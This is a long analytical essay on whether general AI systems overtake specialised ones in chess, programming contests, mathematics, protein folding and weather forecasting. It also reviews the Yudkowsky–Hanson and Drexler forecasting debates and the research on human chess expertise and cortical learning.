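Leela Chess Zero is the best test of AlphaZero's method against a specialised engine, because it has played Stockfish for years in public championships. For a while it was slightly ahead, winning the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) by 53.5–46.5 in 2019 and by 52.5–47.5 in early 2020. It also won the final of a Chess.com championship that spring (Doggers, *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*).

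Stockfish regained the TCEC title in July 2020, a month before it received its neural network, so the network did not cause the change of leadership, though it probably helped Stockfish stay ahead. Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* reports that Stockfish beat Leela 57.5–42.5 in 2025, which corresponds to a lead of 52 Elo points. Leela did not reach the 2026 final. Stockfish beat a newer engine, Reckless, 59–41 for its twelfth title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

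Better hardware is an unlikely explanation. Schröder (2026), in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, asked whether TCEC was fair to Leela, since Stockfish could run 512 threads on ordinary processors while Leela had eight graphics processors. Jonathan Rosenthal replied in the same discussion that Leela's graphics processors cost more than Stockfish's processors and could draw 4,600 watts, compared with 720. Andrew Grant added that Leela had fallen from first place to fifth in rapid games on Chess.com's hardware, which had not changed for years.

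Stockfish's lead still owes a lot to Leela. The developers of Stockfish 14 trained its network partly on billions of positions that Leela had evaluated, and by version 19 they were using a strong Leela network to evaluate hundreds of billions. Leela's large network judges positions well but slowly, and Stockfish's small network learns to approximate those judgements fast enough for deep search. Much of Stockfish's knowledge therefore came from AlphaZero's general method, even though Stockfish is a specialised engine and now beats engines that use that method. In chess, the performance reading was briefly true of a general method but is now false. It has never been true of a general system, since even the best language models are still weaker than a modest engine.

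### o3 and the model built for a contest

Programming competitions allow a more direct comparison between a general system and a specialised one, because OpenAI built both. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming competition for school students. In 2024 it had six problems worth 100 points each, and contestants could submit up to 50 programs per problem.

OpenAI began with o1, a general reasoning model that placed in the 89th percentile on questions from the competition website Codeforces, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the company turned o1 into a specialist called o1-ioi. Researchers continued its reinforcement learning, focusing on difficult programming problems, and taught it to write better C++ and use the submission format of the International Olympiad in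 Informatics. The model could also run its programs and correct them before answering.

They then added a procedure designed for the contest. They split each problem into its scored parts and had the model write 10,000 programs for each part. Software grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted programs from different groups in turn. This made them less likely to miss a correct program among thousands of similar wrong ones.

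*OpenAI's o1 Competing on IOI* (El-Kishky, 2024) reports that o1-ioi scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, placing it in the 49th percentile. When OpenAI relaxed the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 362, just enough for a gold medal. The general model o3 later scored 396 on the same problems with only 50 submissions for each. It received each problem whole and wrote 1,024 programs for it, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most reasoning. o3 sometimes wrote a slow, simple program to test the answers of a fast one, though nobody had taught it a procedure for checking its work.

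Codeforces ratings give a rough measure of what each change contributed. The original o1 had a rating of 1673. Extra training on programming raised this to 1807, and the contest procedure then raised it to 2214, a gain about three times as large. o3 reached 2724 without either. That is 510 points above o1 with both, which corresponds to an expected score of 95% against it.

This is a clear win for a general system, but o3 was also a newer model trained with much more reinforcement learning. OpenAI has published little about that training, which surely included plenty of programming. A fairer comparison would be between o3 and an "o3-ioi", trained further from o3 in the same way as the specialist, and that model might well have beaten o3. The result shows that a new general model can overtake a specialist built on an older one, but it doesn't show that specialisation has stopped helping.

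The 2025 contest supports the same conclusion. The Decoder reported that OpenAI reached gold level there without training a model for the event. The team used a group of general models, and the best of them was the same model, unmodified, that had just reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Other researchers got similar results by specialising. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold level on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. They generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour and submitted from the groups in turn, much as OpenAI had done with o1-ioi. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a complete process for turning general models into competition programmers. Additional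 training improved the score of the smaller model, Nemotron-3-Nano-CC, on first attempts. It reached gold level once it could also revise its programs repeatedly, with 50 submissions. Specialisation evidently remains useful to anyone who does not have the largest general model.

### Mathematics from 2024 to 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems, worth seven points each. In 2024, two specialised systems from Google DeepMind together scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three problems and AlphaGeometry 2 solved one. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's method, treating each step of a proof as a move in a game. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas students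 have two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35 points, enough for gold, with language models that read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the students' time limit. OpenAI attributed its result to general reinforcement learning and longer reasoning rather than to methods specific to the task. Google DeepMind gave its model, a version of the general system Gemini, more help preparing for the exam. It trained the model on material that included theorem proving, and gave it a collection of good solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems.

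These models needed less time and less human help than AlphaProof had, but specialised systems performed about as well as they did in competition mathematics. Aristotle, which the company Harmonic built for mathematics and which writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five of the six problems in 2025.

In 2026, AI models proved results that mathematicians had long sought. These proofs are strong evidence of ability, but they support the performance reading only if the models that found them were general. A computer can check that a proof is correct, but the check doesn't show how much of the model's training was in mathematics.

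### Proteins and hurricanes

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules called amino acids, and each chain folds into a particular shape. Predicting the shape from the sequence of amino acids had been an open problem for 50 years when DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved it for single proteins. In a blind test in 2020, its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry.

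AlphaFold's designers built in a lot of knowledge. The program first searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein. The network also has operations that make its estimated distances consistent, since the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus that from B to C. It learned the rest from about 170,000 experimentally determined structures. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, has simpler machinery for geometry and relies less on related proteins, which is the direction Sutton recommends. But it is still a system for predicting molecular structure.

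Conventional weather forecasts divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of physics for each cell, which takes hours on a supercomputer. In 2023, DeepMind's GraphCast learned from 39 years of records to predict the weather six hours ahead, and made longer forecasts by repeating that step. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single TPU, and was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures.

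In 2025, DeepMind released a more specialised model for hurricanes, which it also trained on a database of nearly 5,000 observed storms. In the company's tests, the model's five-day predictions of a storm's position were on average 140 km closer to the true position than those of the leading conventional system.

Here a general method, learning from data, overtook one based on detailed knowledge of physics. Sutton's lesson therefore holds, but GraphCast is a specialised system that can only forecast the weather. It also still relies on physics, because the historical records it learned from combine observations with the output of a conventional weather model. As with Stockfish and Leela, one approach supplied training data for another.

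AlphaFold beat other specialised programs, and the weather models beat conventional forecasts. Neither contest included a general system, so these results do not measure how far behind a language model would be.

### The cases compared

| Case | Result | Budget | Design for the task | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 2018: AlphaZero and Stockfish | AlphaZero scored about 57% | 44 processor cores each, plus 4 TPUs for AlphaZero | AlphaZero: rules and encoding. Stockfish: handwritten evaluation | General method |
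| Chess, 2025: Leela and Stockfish | Stockfish won 57.5–42.5 | 8 graphics processors against 512 threads | Leela: little. Stockfish: search and network inputs designed for chess | Specialised system |
| IOI 2024 problems: o3 and o1-ioi | 396 points against 213 | 50 submissions each; o3 had more training | o3: very little. o1-ioi: extra training and a contest procedure | General system |
| IMO: AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 (2024), general models (2025) | 28 points, then 35 | Up to three days per problem, then two sessions of 4.5 hours | 2024: formal proofs and human translation. 2025: some preparation for Google's model | General systems, but a specialist matched them in 2025 |
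| Protein structure, 2020: AlphaFold 2 and other specialists | Median error of 0.96 ångströms against 2.8 | About 170,000 known structures for training | Extensive | Specialised system; no general one took part |
| Hurricane tracks, 2025: DeepMind and conventional forecasts | 140 km closer at five days | Decades of weather records and nearly 5,000 storms for training | Training data on storms | Specialised system; no general one took part |

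Four things seem to separate the tasks where general systems have done well from the tasks where specialised ones lead. This is an interpretation of a few cases, and no experiment has tested them separately.

Specialists are easier to train when simulation takes little compute. A chess program can play millions of games against itself with very little compute per game, and the rules determine who has won. This can't fully explain specialists' success, because a computer can also check code or a Lean proof quickly, and general models are good at writing both. Automatic checking is just as useful for training general models, as long as they can express their answers in text.

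That condition does not hold for weather and proteins, where the important data are not text. A language model may have been trained on every meteorology textbook but not on 39 years of worldwide measurements. Its developer could train it further on such data, but would then be training a weather model inside a language model, and would need a reason to prefer that to a small, separate weather model.

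Speed per decision matters most in chess. Stockfish can examine more than 500 million positions per second on the best hardware. If a language model writes 100 words per second and needs 500 words to assess a position, it takes five seconds. Stockfish could examine 2.5 billion positions in that time, so the language model's judgement would have to be extraordinarily good to compensate. A contestant at the IOI has hours for a few problems, so slow and careful reasoning is much less of a disadvantage there.

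Overlap with other tasks may be the most important factor in whether a general model overtakes a specialised one. Competition programming draws on algebra, logic, careful reading and ordinary programming, and companies train their general models heavily on all of these for commercial reasons. A general model has therefore already learned most of what a programming contest requires. Very little of what it learns from other tasks helps it predict how a protein folds. Goldfeder and colleagues argued in 2026 that specialists must win, but their argument leaves out this overlap, so it fits proteins better than programming.

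If this interpretation is right, general systems should next overtake specialised ones in work where people mostly read, write and reason, such as contract review. This should happen most slowly where decisions take microseconds or the data come from instruments.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Forecasters have used cases like these to argue about how advanced AI will arrive. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, and Robin Hanson, an economist, debated whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. They returned to the question in October 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. After three days of training, it won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

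Yudkowsky considered AlphaGo Zero evidence for his side. He argued that its strength came from a simple design and a learning method, not from the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over centuries. He also argued that other abilities may be like Go in this respect, so a good enough learning method could replace most of what human experts know. A single project with the right method might then move ahead very quickly, without buying or copying thousands of skills from others.

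Hanson did not dispute what AlphaGo Zero achieved, but he thought it proved little about general intelligence. He argued that some narrow tasks happen to suit a single simple tool, and that most human jobs require many tools. People hear about the tasks where a simple tool works, and Go was one of them. One striking success at a narrow task is therefore roughly what both sides should have expected.

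Later cases count against Hanson's second premise. Transformers trained first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning can write programs, prove theorems and play passable chess, which is much closer to one tool for many tasks than Hanson expected. AlphaZero and MuZero are weaker evidence because they needed a new network for each game. But DreamerV3 relies on many small techniques that each help with only some tasks, and AlphaFold needed its own design, so there is certainly more than one tool.

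Yudkowsky's conclusion does not follow even if his premises are largely right, because a general method can be powerful without giving one project a lasting lead if competitors can adopt it too. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic improved their general models over several years by training successive versions on similar principles, and all three companies have models near the top of the Lichess-based ranking. However, these cases do not show what would happen if a model could improve its own learning method much faster than people can, which is what Yudkowsky mainly had in mind.

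### Drexler's specialised services

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took a different view in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected advanced AI to consist of a large collection of services, each doing a limited task such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some of these services would develop new ones when people needed them, so the collection would be general without anyone having to build a single agent that could do everything.

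Drexler assumes that people can divide most useful work into tasks with clear limits, and that specialised services will do these tasks at least as well as one general system and be cheaper to run. He also assumes that AI can automate its own development task by task, with systems that design, train and test other systems. He distinguishes learning from competence, so a very general learning process could produce a narrow service.

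The weather models, AlphaFold and Stockfish fit this picture. Each does one job extremely well at low cost, and a general model can call on any of them when it needs a forecast, a protein structure or a chess move. However, o3's victory over o1-ioi and the use of one unmodified model for both 2025 Olympiads count against the premise that specialised services will be at least as good as general ones. When tasks overlap heavily, maintaining a separate service for each means teaching the same skills many times.

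The *StarCraft* programs that McPheeters tested partly fit both pictures, because each is a narrow service but was developed by a single general model. Drexler's argument allows for automated development, but he expected many specialised systems to share the work.

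## Evidence from human chess players and from brains

Chess is only about 1,500 years old, so no part of the human brain can have evolved for it. The evidence supports, with some qualifications, the view that a human chess player is a general learner that has specialised. A chess master's knowledge is mostly specific to chess, but people seem to acquire such knowledge in much the same way in many other fields, and general ability helps somewhat, at least at the start. Researchers still disagree about whether a single procedure does the learning throughout the brain.

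### Sixteen pieces in five seconds

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how masters and weaker players think about a position. Masters considered better moves, but no more of them than weaker players did. They could also rebuild a position almost perfectly from memory after looking at it for a few seconds.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each saw a position for five seconds and then tried to set it up on an empty board. Some positions came from real games, and in others the same pieces stood on random squares. The table gives the approximate number of pieces each player placed correctly at the first attempt.

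| Position | Master | Club player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a real game, 24–26 pieces | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| End of a real game, 12–15 pieces | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Middle-game pieces on random squares | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

The master had no advantage on the random boards, so his success can't have come from an unusually good memory for objects in general. Chase and Simon proposed that he saw the pieces in *chunks*, familiar groups that a person recognises and remembers as single units. The letters FBICIANASA are hard to remember as ten separate items but easy to remember as the names of three American agencies. Similarly, a player who can hold five items in short-term memory can remember five single pieces, or more than 20 pieces in groups of four or five.

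Chase and Simon timed the players to find the boundaries between chunks. In a separate task, players copied a position that stayed in view. They rarely paused for more than two seconds between pieces unless they looked back at the original, so Chase and Simon treated longer pauses in the memory test as boundaries. Pieces that a player put down in quick succession tended to defend each other, stand next to each other, or share a colour and type. Pieces on either side of a long pause had such connections about as often as expected by chance.

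The master's chunks were highly specific to chess. Of the 77 he produced in 14 positions, 47 included a chain of pawns, and over three quarters were pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour. The usual estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks. Masters remember a position less well in mirror image, which suggests that each chunk is tied to particular squares. Human chess memory apparently differs in this respect from Michie's matchbox machine, which treated reflected positions as the same.

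Chase and Simon expected better players to remember larger chunks but the same number of them. As expected, the master's first chunk in middle-game positions was larger than the beginner's (3.8 pieces against 2.4), but he also recalled more chunks (7.7 against 5.3). He may have grouped chunks into larger patterns, or filled gaps by working out where pieces usually stand. The study also tested only one master, who was not playing much at the time. PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* describes an experiment in which beginners, too, remembered real positions better than random ones, so people seem to start learning useful patterns early.

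Researchers have found the same difference in recall between meaningful and random material among experts at Go, bridge, electronics, computer programming and basketball. These results are more relevant to universal learning than the chess result alone, because the chunks differ completely from field to field but people seem to acquire them in a similar way, as the one-algorithm reading predicts. The evidence is indirect, because a memory test measures what an expert has stored, not how the brain came to store it.

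### The small advantage on random boards

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, found that experts keep some of their advantage on random material, although textbooks had said for years that they lose all of it. They collected 13 experiments with random boards, and the strongest group had remembered more pieces than the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, the chance of a result this lopsided would be about 0.17%. The only exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment. Most of the others had too few players to detect the difference individually.

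Stronger players remember random boards only slightly better than weaker ones. An extra 400 Elo points is associated with remembering about one more piece on a random board and about five more on a board from a real game. Gobet and Simon argued that random boards sometimes contain familiar patterns by chance, and that a player who knows more patterns will recognise more of them. In their computer simulations, a program that had learned patterns, or "chunks", from real games also remembered more of a random board as it learned more of them.

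They rejected the alternative explanation that strong players have better memories in general, because the few studies available had found no advantage for chess players outside chess. That reason is weaker now, because later research co-written by Gobet found that better players do tend to have somewhat better short-term memory. Better general memory may therefore explain part of the advantage on random boards, but it could hardly explain the much larger advantage on real ones.

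### Intelligence and the problem of strong players

*The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016), a later meta-analysis, combined the results of 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Chess skill had a correlation of 0.24 with *fluid reasoning*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and almost the same correlation with short-term memory, mental speed, and vocabulary and general knowledge. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so each of these abilities accounts for about 6% of the differences in chess skill. Surprisingly for a board game, numerical ability had a stronger correlation (0.35) than visual and spatial ability (0.13).

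The original analysis contained an error in how it combined several results from the same people. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2018) reported a corrected average correlation of 0.22 in *Corrigendum to “the relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill”*. The correlations with fluid reasoning and short-term memory remained statistically significant, but those with mental speed and knowledge did not.

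In the original analysis, fluid reasoning mattered more for young players (0.32) than for adults (0.11), and more for players without an official ranking (0.32) than for ranked players (0.14). One explanation is that general ability helps people learn the game, after which their chess knowledge matters more. However, all the adults were ranked and most of the young players were not. The studies also used ratings to measure the skill of ranked players, but nearly always used a chess test for unranked players. The data therefore can't show whether age, skill or the kind of measurement caused the difference.

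Studying only strong players also distorts the correlations between ability, practice and skill. Suppose that ability and practice are each worth 1, 2 or 3 points, that all nine combinations are equally common, and that chess skill is the sum of the two. Ability and skill then have a correlation of 0.71. If a researcher studies only players with at least 5 points of skill, three combinations remain: 2 + 3, 3 + 2 and 3 + 3. The correlation between ability and skill falls to 0.50. Ability and practice, which were uncorrelated in the whole population, now have a correlation of −0.50, because a player with less of one needs more of the other to get into the group.

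Something like this probably happened in a study of young players by Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet. In an elite group of 23 children, intelligence and chess skill correlated at −0.51, and the more intelligent children had practised less. Including this one result lowered the meta-analysis's average correlation between chess skill and full IQ tests from 0.24 to 0.10. The result is not good evidence that intelligence makes people worse at chess.

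A narrow range of ratings explains only part of the low correlation for ranked players. Their ratings had an average standard deviation of 148 points, compared with the 200 that the Elo system assumes. The usual correction raises the correlation between fluid reasoning and skill from 0.14 to about 0.19, which is still well below 0.32. But the correction doesn't account for people who never took up chess or soon gave it up.

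In *Checking the “Academic Selection” argument*, Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues compared chess players with non-players and found that the players scored about half a standard deviation higher on tests of general abilities. This fits the one-system reading to some extent, since it suggests chess skill draws on abilities that are useful elsewhere. But it could mean that able people take up chess, that chess improves general ability, or both.

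### Whether chess lessons help with anything else

Experiments can separate these possibilities by giving chess lessons to some children and not to others. The question also matters in practice, because Yakushina, Vasukova and Dolgikh (2025) mention recommendations to include chess in children's education. A benefit is plausible. *Your move*, a study of chess lessons and mathematics scores, recounts the argument that chess players use coordinates, calculate continuously, and analyse positions much as mathematicians analyse problems.

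The first results looked encouraging. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?*, combined 24 studies and found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations, with 0.38 for mathematics and 0.25 for reading and writing. A gain of 0.38 would put the average child in the chess group ahead of about 65% of the comparison group.

Most of these studies compared chess lessons with ordinary school activities. Children who take chess lessons may try harder on a test because the activity is new and exciting, or because their teachers expect them to improve. An *active control group* does some other new activity for the same amount of time, to account for this. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, found that the benefits of several kinds of training nearly vanished in comparisons with active control groups. The effects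 below are on abilities outside the training, in standard deviations.

| Training | Without active control groups | With active control groups |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 (average of all studies) | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations, even against active control groups. People therefore seem to transfer what they learn to similar tasks much more easily than to distant ones. The finding for music is disputed. *Near and far transfer* reanalyses data from a later meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet and reports a significant benefit. It also criticises how they separated similar tasks from distant ones.

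The only earlier chess study with an active control group did not test mathematics, so Sala and Gobet ran two experiments in Italian schools (*Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?*, 2017). In the first, 53 children had 25 hours of chess lessons, 82 had 25 hours of draughts lessons, and 98 had only their normal lessons. After adjustment for age and earlier scores, the chess group averaged 1.64 out of 6 on a mathematics test, the draughts group 1.75 and the others 1.83. These differences could easily be due to chance.

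In the second experiment, 15 hours of chess or Go replaced some lessons in mathematics and science. The chess class scored 2.30, the Go class 1.63 and the class with normal lessons 2.60. Each group was a single class, so differences between teachers or classmates could have affected the result. The test also had only six questions. These experiments make a large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

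In a much larger trial in England, about half of 3,865 pupils aged nine and ten received between 25 and 30 hours of chess lessons over a year. A year after the lessons ended, John Jerrim and colleagues found no difference between the two groups in national examinations in mathematics, science and literacy. The trial had no active control group, but that flaw usually makes lessons look better than they are, so it can't easily explain the lack of an effect. The lessons may still have had a benefit that faded within a year.

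Thirty hours is also very little chess practice. Simon and Chase estimated that reaching a high level takes about 10,000 hours, more than 300 times as long. Researchers can't randomly assign children to become chess masters, so experiments can't easily show how mastery affects other abilities.

The evidence that people learn chess by specialising one general system is therefore mixed. People with higher general ability tend to play better chess, particularly among beginners and young players, but learning some chess does little for other subjects. This would fit with people using general abilities to learn chunks that are useful only in chess. In language models, too, the gains from chess training may come more from practising written reasoning than from chess.

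### One learning procedure for the cortex

The one-algorithm reading is about how people learn, so the brain may provide more direct evidence. Most of this evidence concerns the *cortex*, the brain's folded outer layer, which plays a large part in perception, language and planning. In the 1970s the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle pointed out that the cortex looks much the same everywhere, with a few layers of cells and similar vertical columns repeated across its surface. He suggested that every region performs the same basic operation and that regions differ mainly in their inputs and outputs.

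In 2015 Jacob Cannell developed this idea in his essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. He proposed that all important mental procedures are learned. In his view, people are born with a learning mechanism, a reward system, a rough plan of the brain's connections and a small set of simple circuits. He also suggested that the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, learn to direct information between regions of the cortex. Cannell regarded AIXI as a formal version of a universal learning machine, but useless in practice.

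Some of his best evidence comes from experiments on ferrets. Researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway that normally carries sound to the auditory cortex. In 2000, Jitendra Sharma and colleagues reported that cells in the rewired cortex had come to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do.

Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur then tested whether such ferrets could see with the rewired cortex. They had rewired only one side of the brain, and they used the normal side to teach each ferret to go to one spout when it saw a light and to another when it heard a sound. They then showed lights that only the rewired side could process. The ferrets usually went to the light spout, whereas they should have gone to the sound spout if they had experienced the lights as sounds.

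This is strong evidence that the input a region receives early in life affects what it learns to do, but it does not show that any region can learn anything. The rewired cortex gave poorer vision than normal visual cortex, although the surgery may have been partly responsible. Hearing and vision also have much in common, since both involve finding patterns in signals that change over time, so a region that can learn either might still be unable to learn grammar or chess.

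Reading is a closer parallel to chess because writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a brain region for it. In people who can read, a small region on the underside of the left half of the brain responds strongly to written words. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (2010) scanned 63 adults, including some who had never learned to read and others who had learned only as adults. The better someone could read, the more this region responded to writing. The brain must therefore develop the region through learning, but it is in nearly the same place in most readers, and scans of young children have shown that connections in their brains before they learn to read predict where it will form.

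Cannell also mentions blind people who navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Scans show that they use parts of the cortex that normally process vision. As with reading, a brain region has learned a task it is unlikely to have evolved for, though in both cases the new task may resemble the old one.

Cannell also argues from the size of the genome, which has about 3 billion letters and can hold about 6 billion bits. He puts the number of connections in the brain at about 100 trillion. Specifying which of 100 billion nerve cells each connection leads to would take about 37 bits per connection. The total would be some 600,000 times what the genome can hold, so genes cannot list the brain's connections one by one.

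However, a short program can produce a very complicated result, such as perfect play at chess, so the genome could contain compact instructions for building a circuit that recognises faces or produces a fear of snakes. Cannell's argument rules out a complete innate wiring diagram, but not a large number of specialised mechanisms.

Many different learning algorithms develop features like those of the visual cortex when they train on natural images. He overstates this evidence too, calling it a "computational proof" that the cortex uses one learning algorithm. If many algorithms produce the same features, finding them in the brain can't show which algorithm produced them, or whether every region uses the same one.

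### Problems that experience teaches too late

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby defend nearly the opposite view, *evolved modularity*. They argue that the mind consists largely of specialised mechanisms that evolved to solve particular problems our ancestors faced, such as finding food, choosing a mate and detecting cheats. They also argue that a purely general learner could not have solved these problems in time.

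One difficulty for a learner with no idea which actions are promising is the number of possibilities. Someone who chooses one of 100 actions every minute has 100^60, or 10^120, possible sequences in an hour, and can try only a tiny fraction of them. Experience may also come too late. Children of close relatives are more likely to have inherited diseases, but one person could not discover this from experience without having many such children, so it would be better to be born with an aversion to mating with siblings.

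A general learner can cope with a very large number of possibilities. By a well-known estimate, there are about 10^120 possible chess games, yet AlphaZero, starting from random moves, learned to play superbly because it could generalise from one position to others. But AlphaZero could lose millions of games without harm, whereas an animal that has to learn about lions by trial and error may die on its first attempt. Cosmides and Tooby's argument is therefore weak for chess but strong for problems where mistakes are fatal or feedback takes years.

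Wheeler and Atkinson, in *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, divide the argument into two requirements. The human mind must have been able to solve every problem that affected our ancestors' survival and reproduction, and it must have done so better than any competing design. They conclude from AI research that general mechanisms with the right specific information might meet the first requirement but not the second. The AI evidence has become more mixed in the 25 or so years since, because general systems have overtaken specialised ones in some tasks, especially those that overlap heavily with others. But natural selection also favours brains that learn quickly and use little energy, and the general systems that have done well needed enormous amounts of data and computation.

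Newborn animals show that some useful behaviour needs very little learning. A foal can stand within about an hour of birth, and newly hatched chicks that have never seen a hen prefer to approach hen-like shapes. Human babies turn towards face-like patterns within hours of birth. Cannell's hypothesis allows for a few innate circuits, and some of these behaviours depend mainly on parts of the brain outside the cortex. The behaviours show that the brain is not completely blank at birth, which hardly anyone disputes, but they do not show how much of the human cortex is specialised from the start.

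Defenders of evolved modularity also point out that the same brain regions have the same functions in nearly everyone, and that damage to one region can remove a single ability. For example, some people can no longer recognise faces after a stroke, although they still recognise other objects. But neither fact shows that a region is innately specialised, because both are also true of the reading area, and reading is learned. The reading area is in a consistent place, and damage to it can leave people unable to read while they can still speak and write.

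### Monkeys that had never seen a face

A better test is to prevent the relevant experience and see whether the specialised region still develops. Michael Arcaro and colleagues did this in 2017 with three monkeys, which saw no faces from birth because the people who raised them wore welding masks. Brain scans later showed that the monkeys had not developed normal regions for faces, though they had developed regions that responded to hands, which they had seen constantly. In pictures, they tended to look at hands, whereas normally raised monkeys looked at faces.

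This is strong evidence against the idea that the face regions develop fully without experience. Other parts of the monkeys' visual system were normal, including the large-scale map of the visual field. An innate map of this kind could help explain why face regions usually form in the same places. Monkeys tend to look straight at faces, so faces usually fall in the centre of the visual field, and the parts of the cortex that process the centre get the most experience of them.

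The result doesn't rule out an innate face region, because a region could exist at birth and then fade or take on another function if it received no suitable input. Other experiments also support an innate contribution. Yoichi Sugita (2008) kept monkeys from seeing faces for six to 24 months, and the monkeys still preferred pictures of faces to pictures of objects when they first saw them. In 2020, N. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues found that the usual face region also responded when people who had been blind from birth felt models of faces with their hands. So the region can apparently acquire its role without visual experience of faces. It may have connections from birth that make it suitable for faces, while much of its specialisation develops through experience.

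Researchers have scanned chess experts to test whether the fusiform face area can also serve a skill that has nothing to do with faces. Bilalić and colleagues (2011) found that it responded more strongly in experts than in novices when they looked at full chess positions, but not isolated pieces. They concluded that the region may help people see any very familiar arrangement of parts as a whole. In the same year, Daniel Krawczyk and colleagues found that face regions did not respond specially to chess positions, even in experts, although other regions did respond differently in experts.

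The studies used different tasks and compared chess with different images, which may explain some of the disagreement. Even if the face region responds to chess, players may not need it for chess, and they may use different nerve cells within it for chess and for faces, since each point in a brain scan covers a very large number of cells. Testing strong players who have lost the ability to recognise faces would be more informative. If they also found it harder to take in chess positions at a glance, the two skills would probably share a mechanism.

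### Whether chess is a domain

A mechanism that serves both faces and chess could be general, or it could be specialised for something else and also used for chess. Which it is depends on what counts as its *domain*, the range of problems for which it is specialised. Wheeler and Atkinson define a domain as a problem, or a set of suitably related problems, that affected how well our ancestors survived and reproduced. By this definition, chess is not a domain. Nobody can have an innate chess mechanism, so every human player must rely on mechanisms that evolved for other purposes.

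Those mechanisms need not form a universal learner. They could include visual memory, planning and the ability to guess an opponent's intentions, each of which might be fairly specialised. Magnus Carlsen's skill, which LeCun and Hassabis interpreted differently, is therefore evidence that human abilities can serve new purposes, but not that they all come from one learning procedure.

Wheeler and Atkinson also separate a mechanism from the information it uses. A general mechanism can use specific information, as when one memory system stores both telephone numbers and chess openings. Experiments on recall and on chess lessons mainly test the information, and show that most of what players learn is useful only in chess. The studies of rewired ferrets and of monkeys raised without seeing faces provide evidence about the mechanism, and show that experience can greatly change what a brain region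 does. A skill can therefore be narrow in use even though the mechanism that produced it is general.

The generality of that process is a matter of degree. Wheeler and Atkinson note that a desktop computer is more general than a pocket calculator, which is more general than an abacus. They acknowledge that there may be no firm line between specialised and general mechanisms, because it is hard to say which problems are related closely enough to form one domain. Recognising faces, animal tracks and edible plants could count as three domains or as one. If many such problems shaped the same mechanism at once, evolution could have made it fairly general without favouring generality for its own sake.
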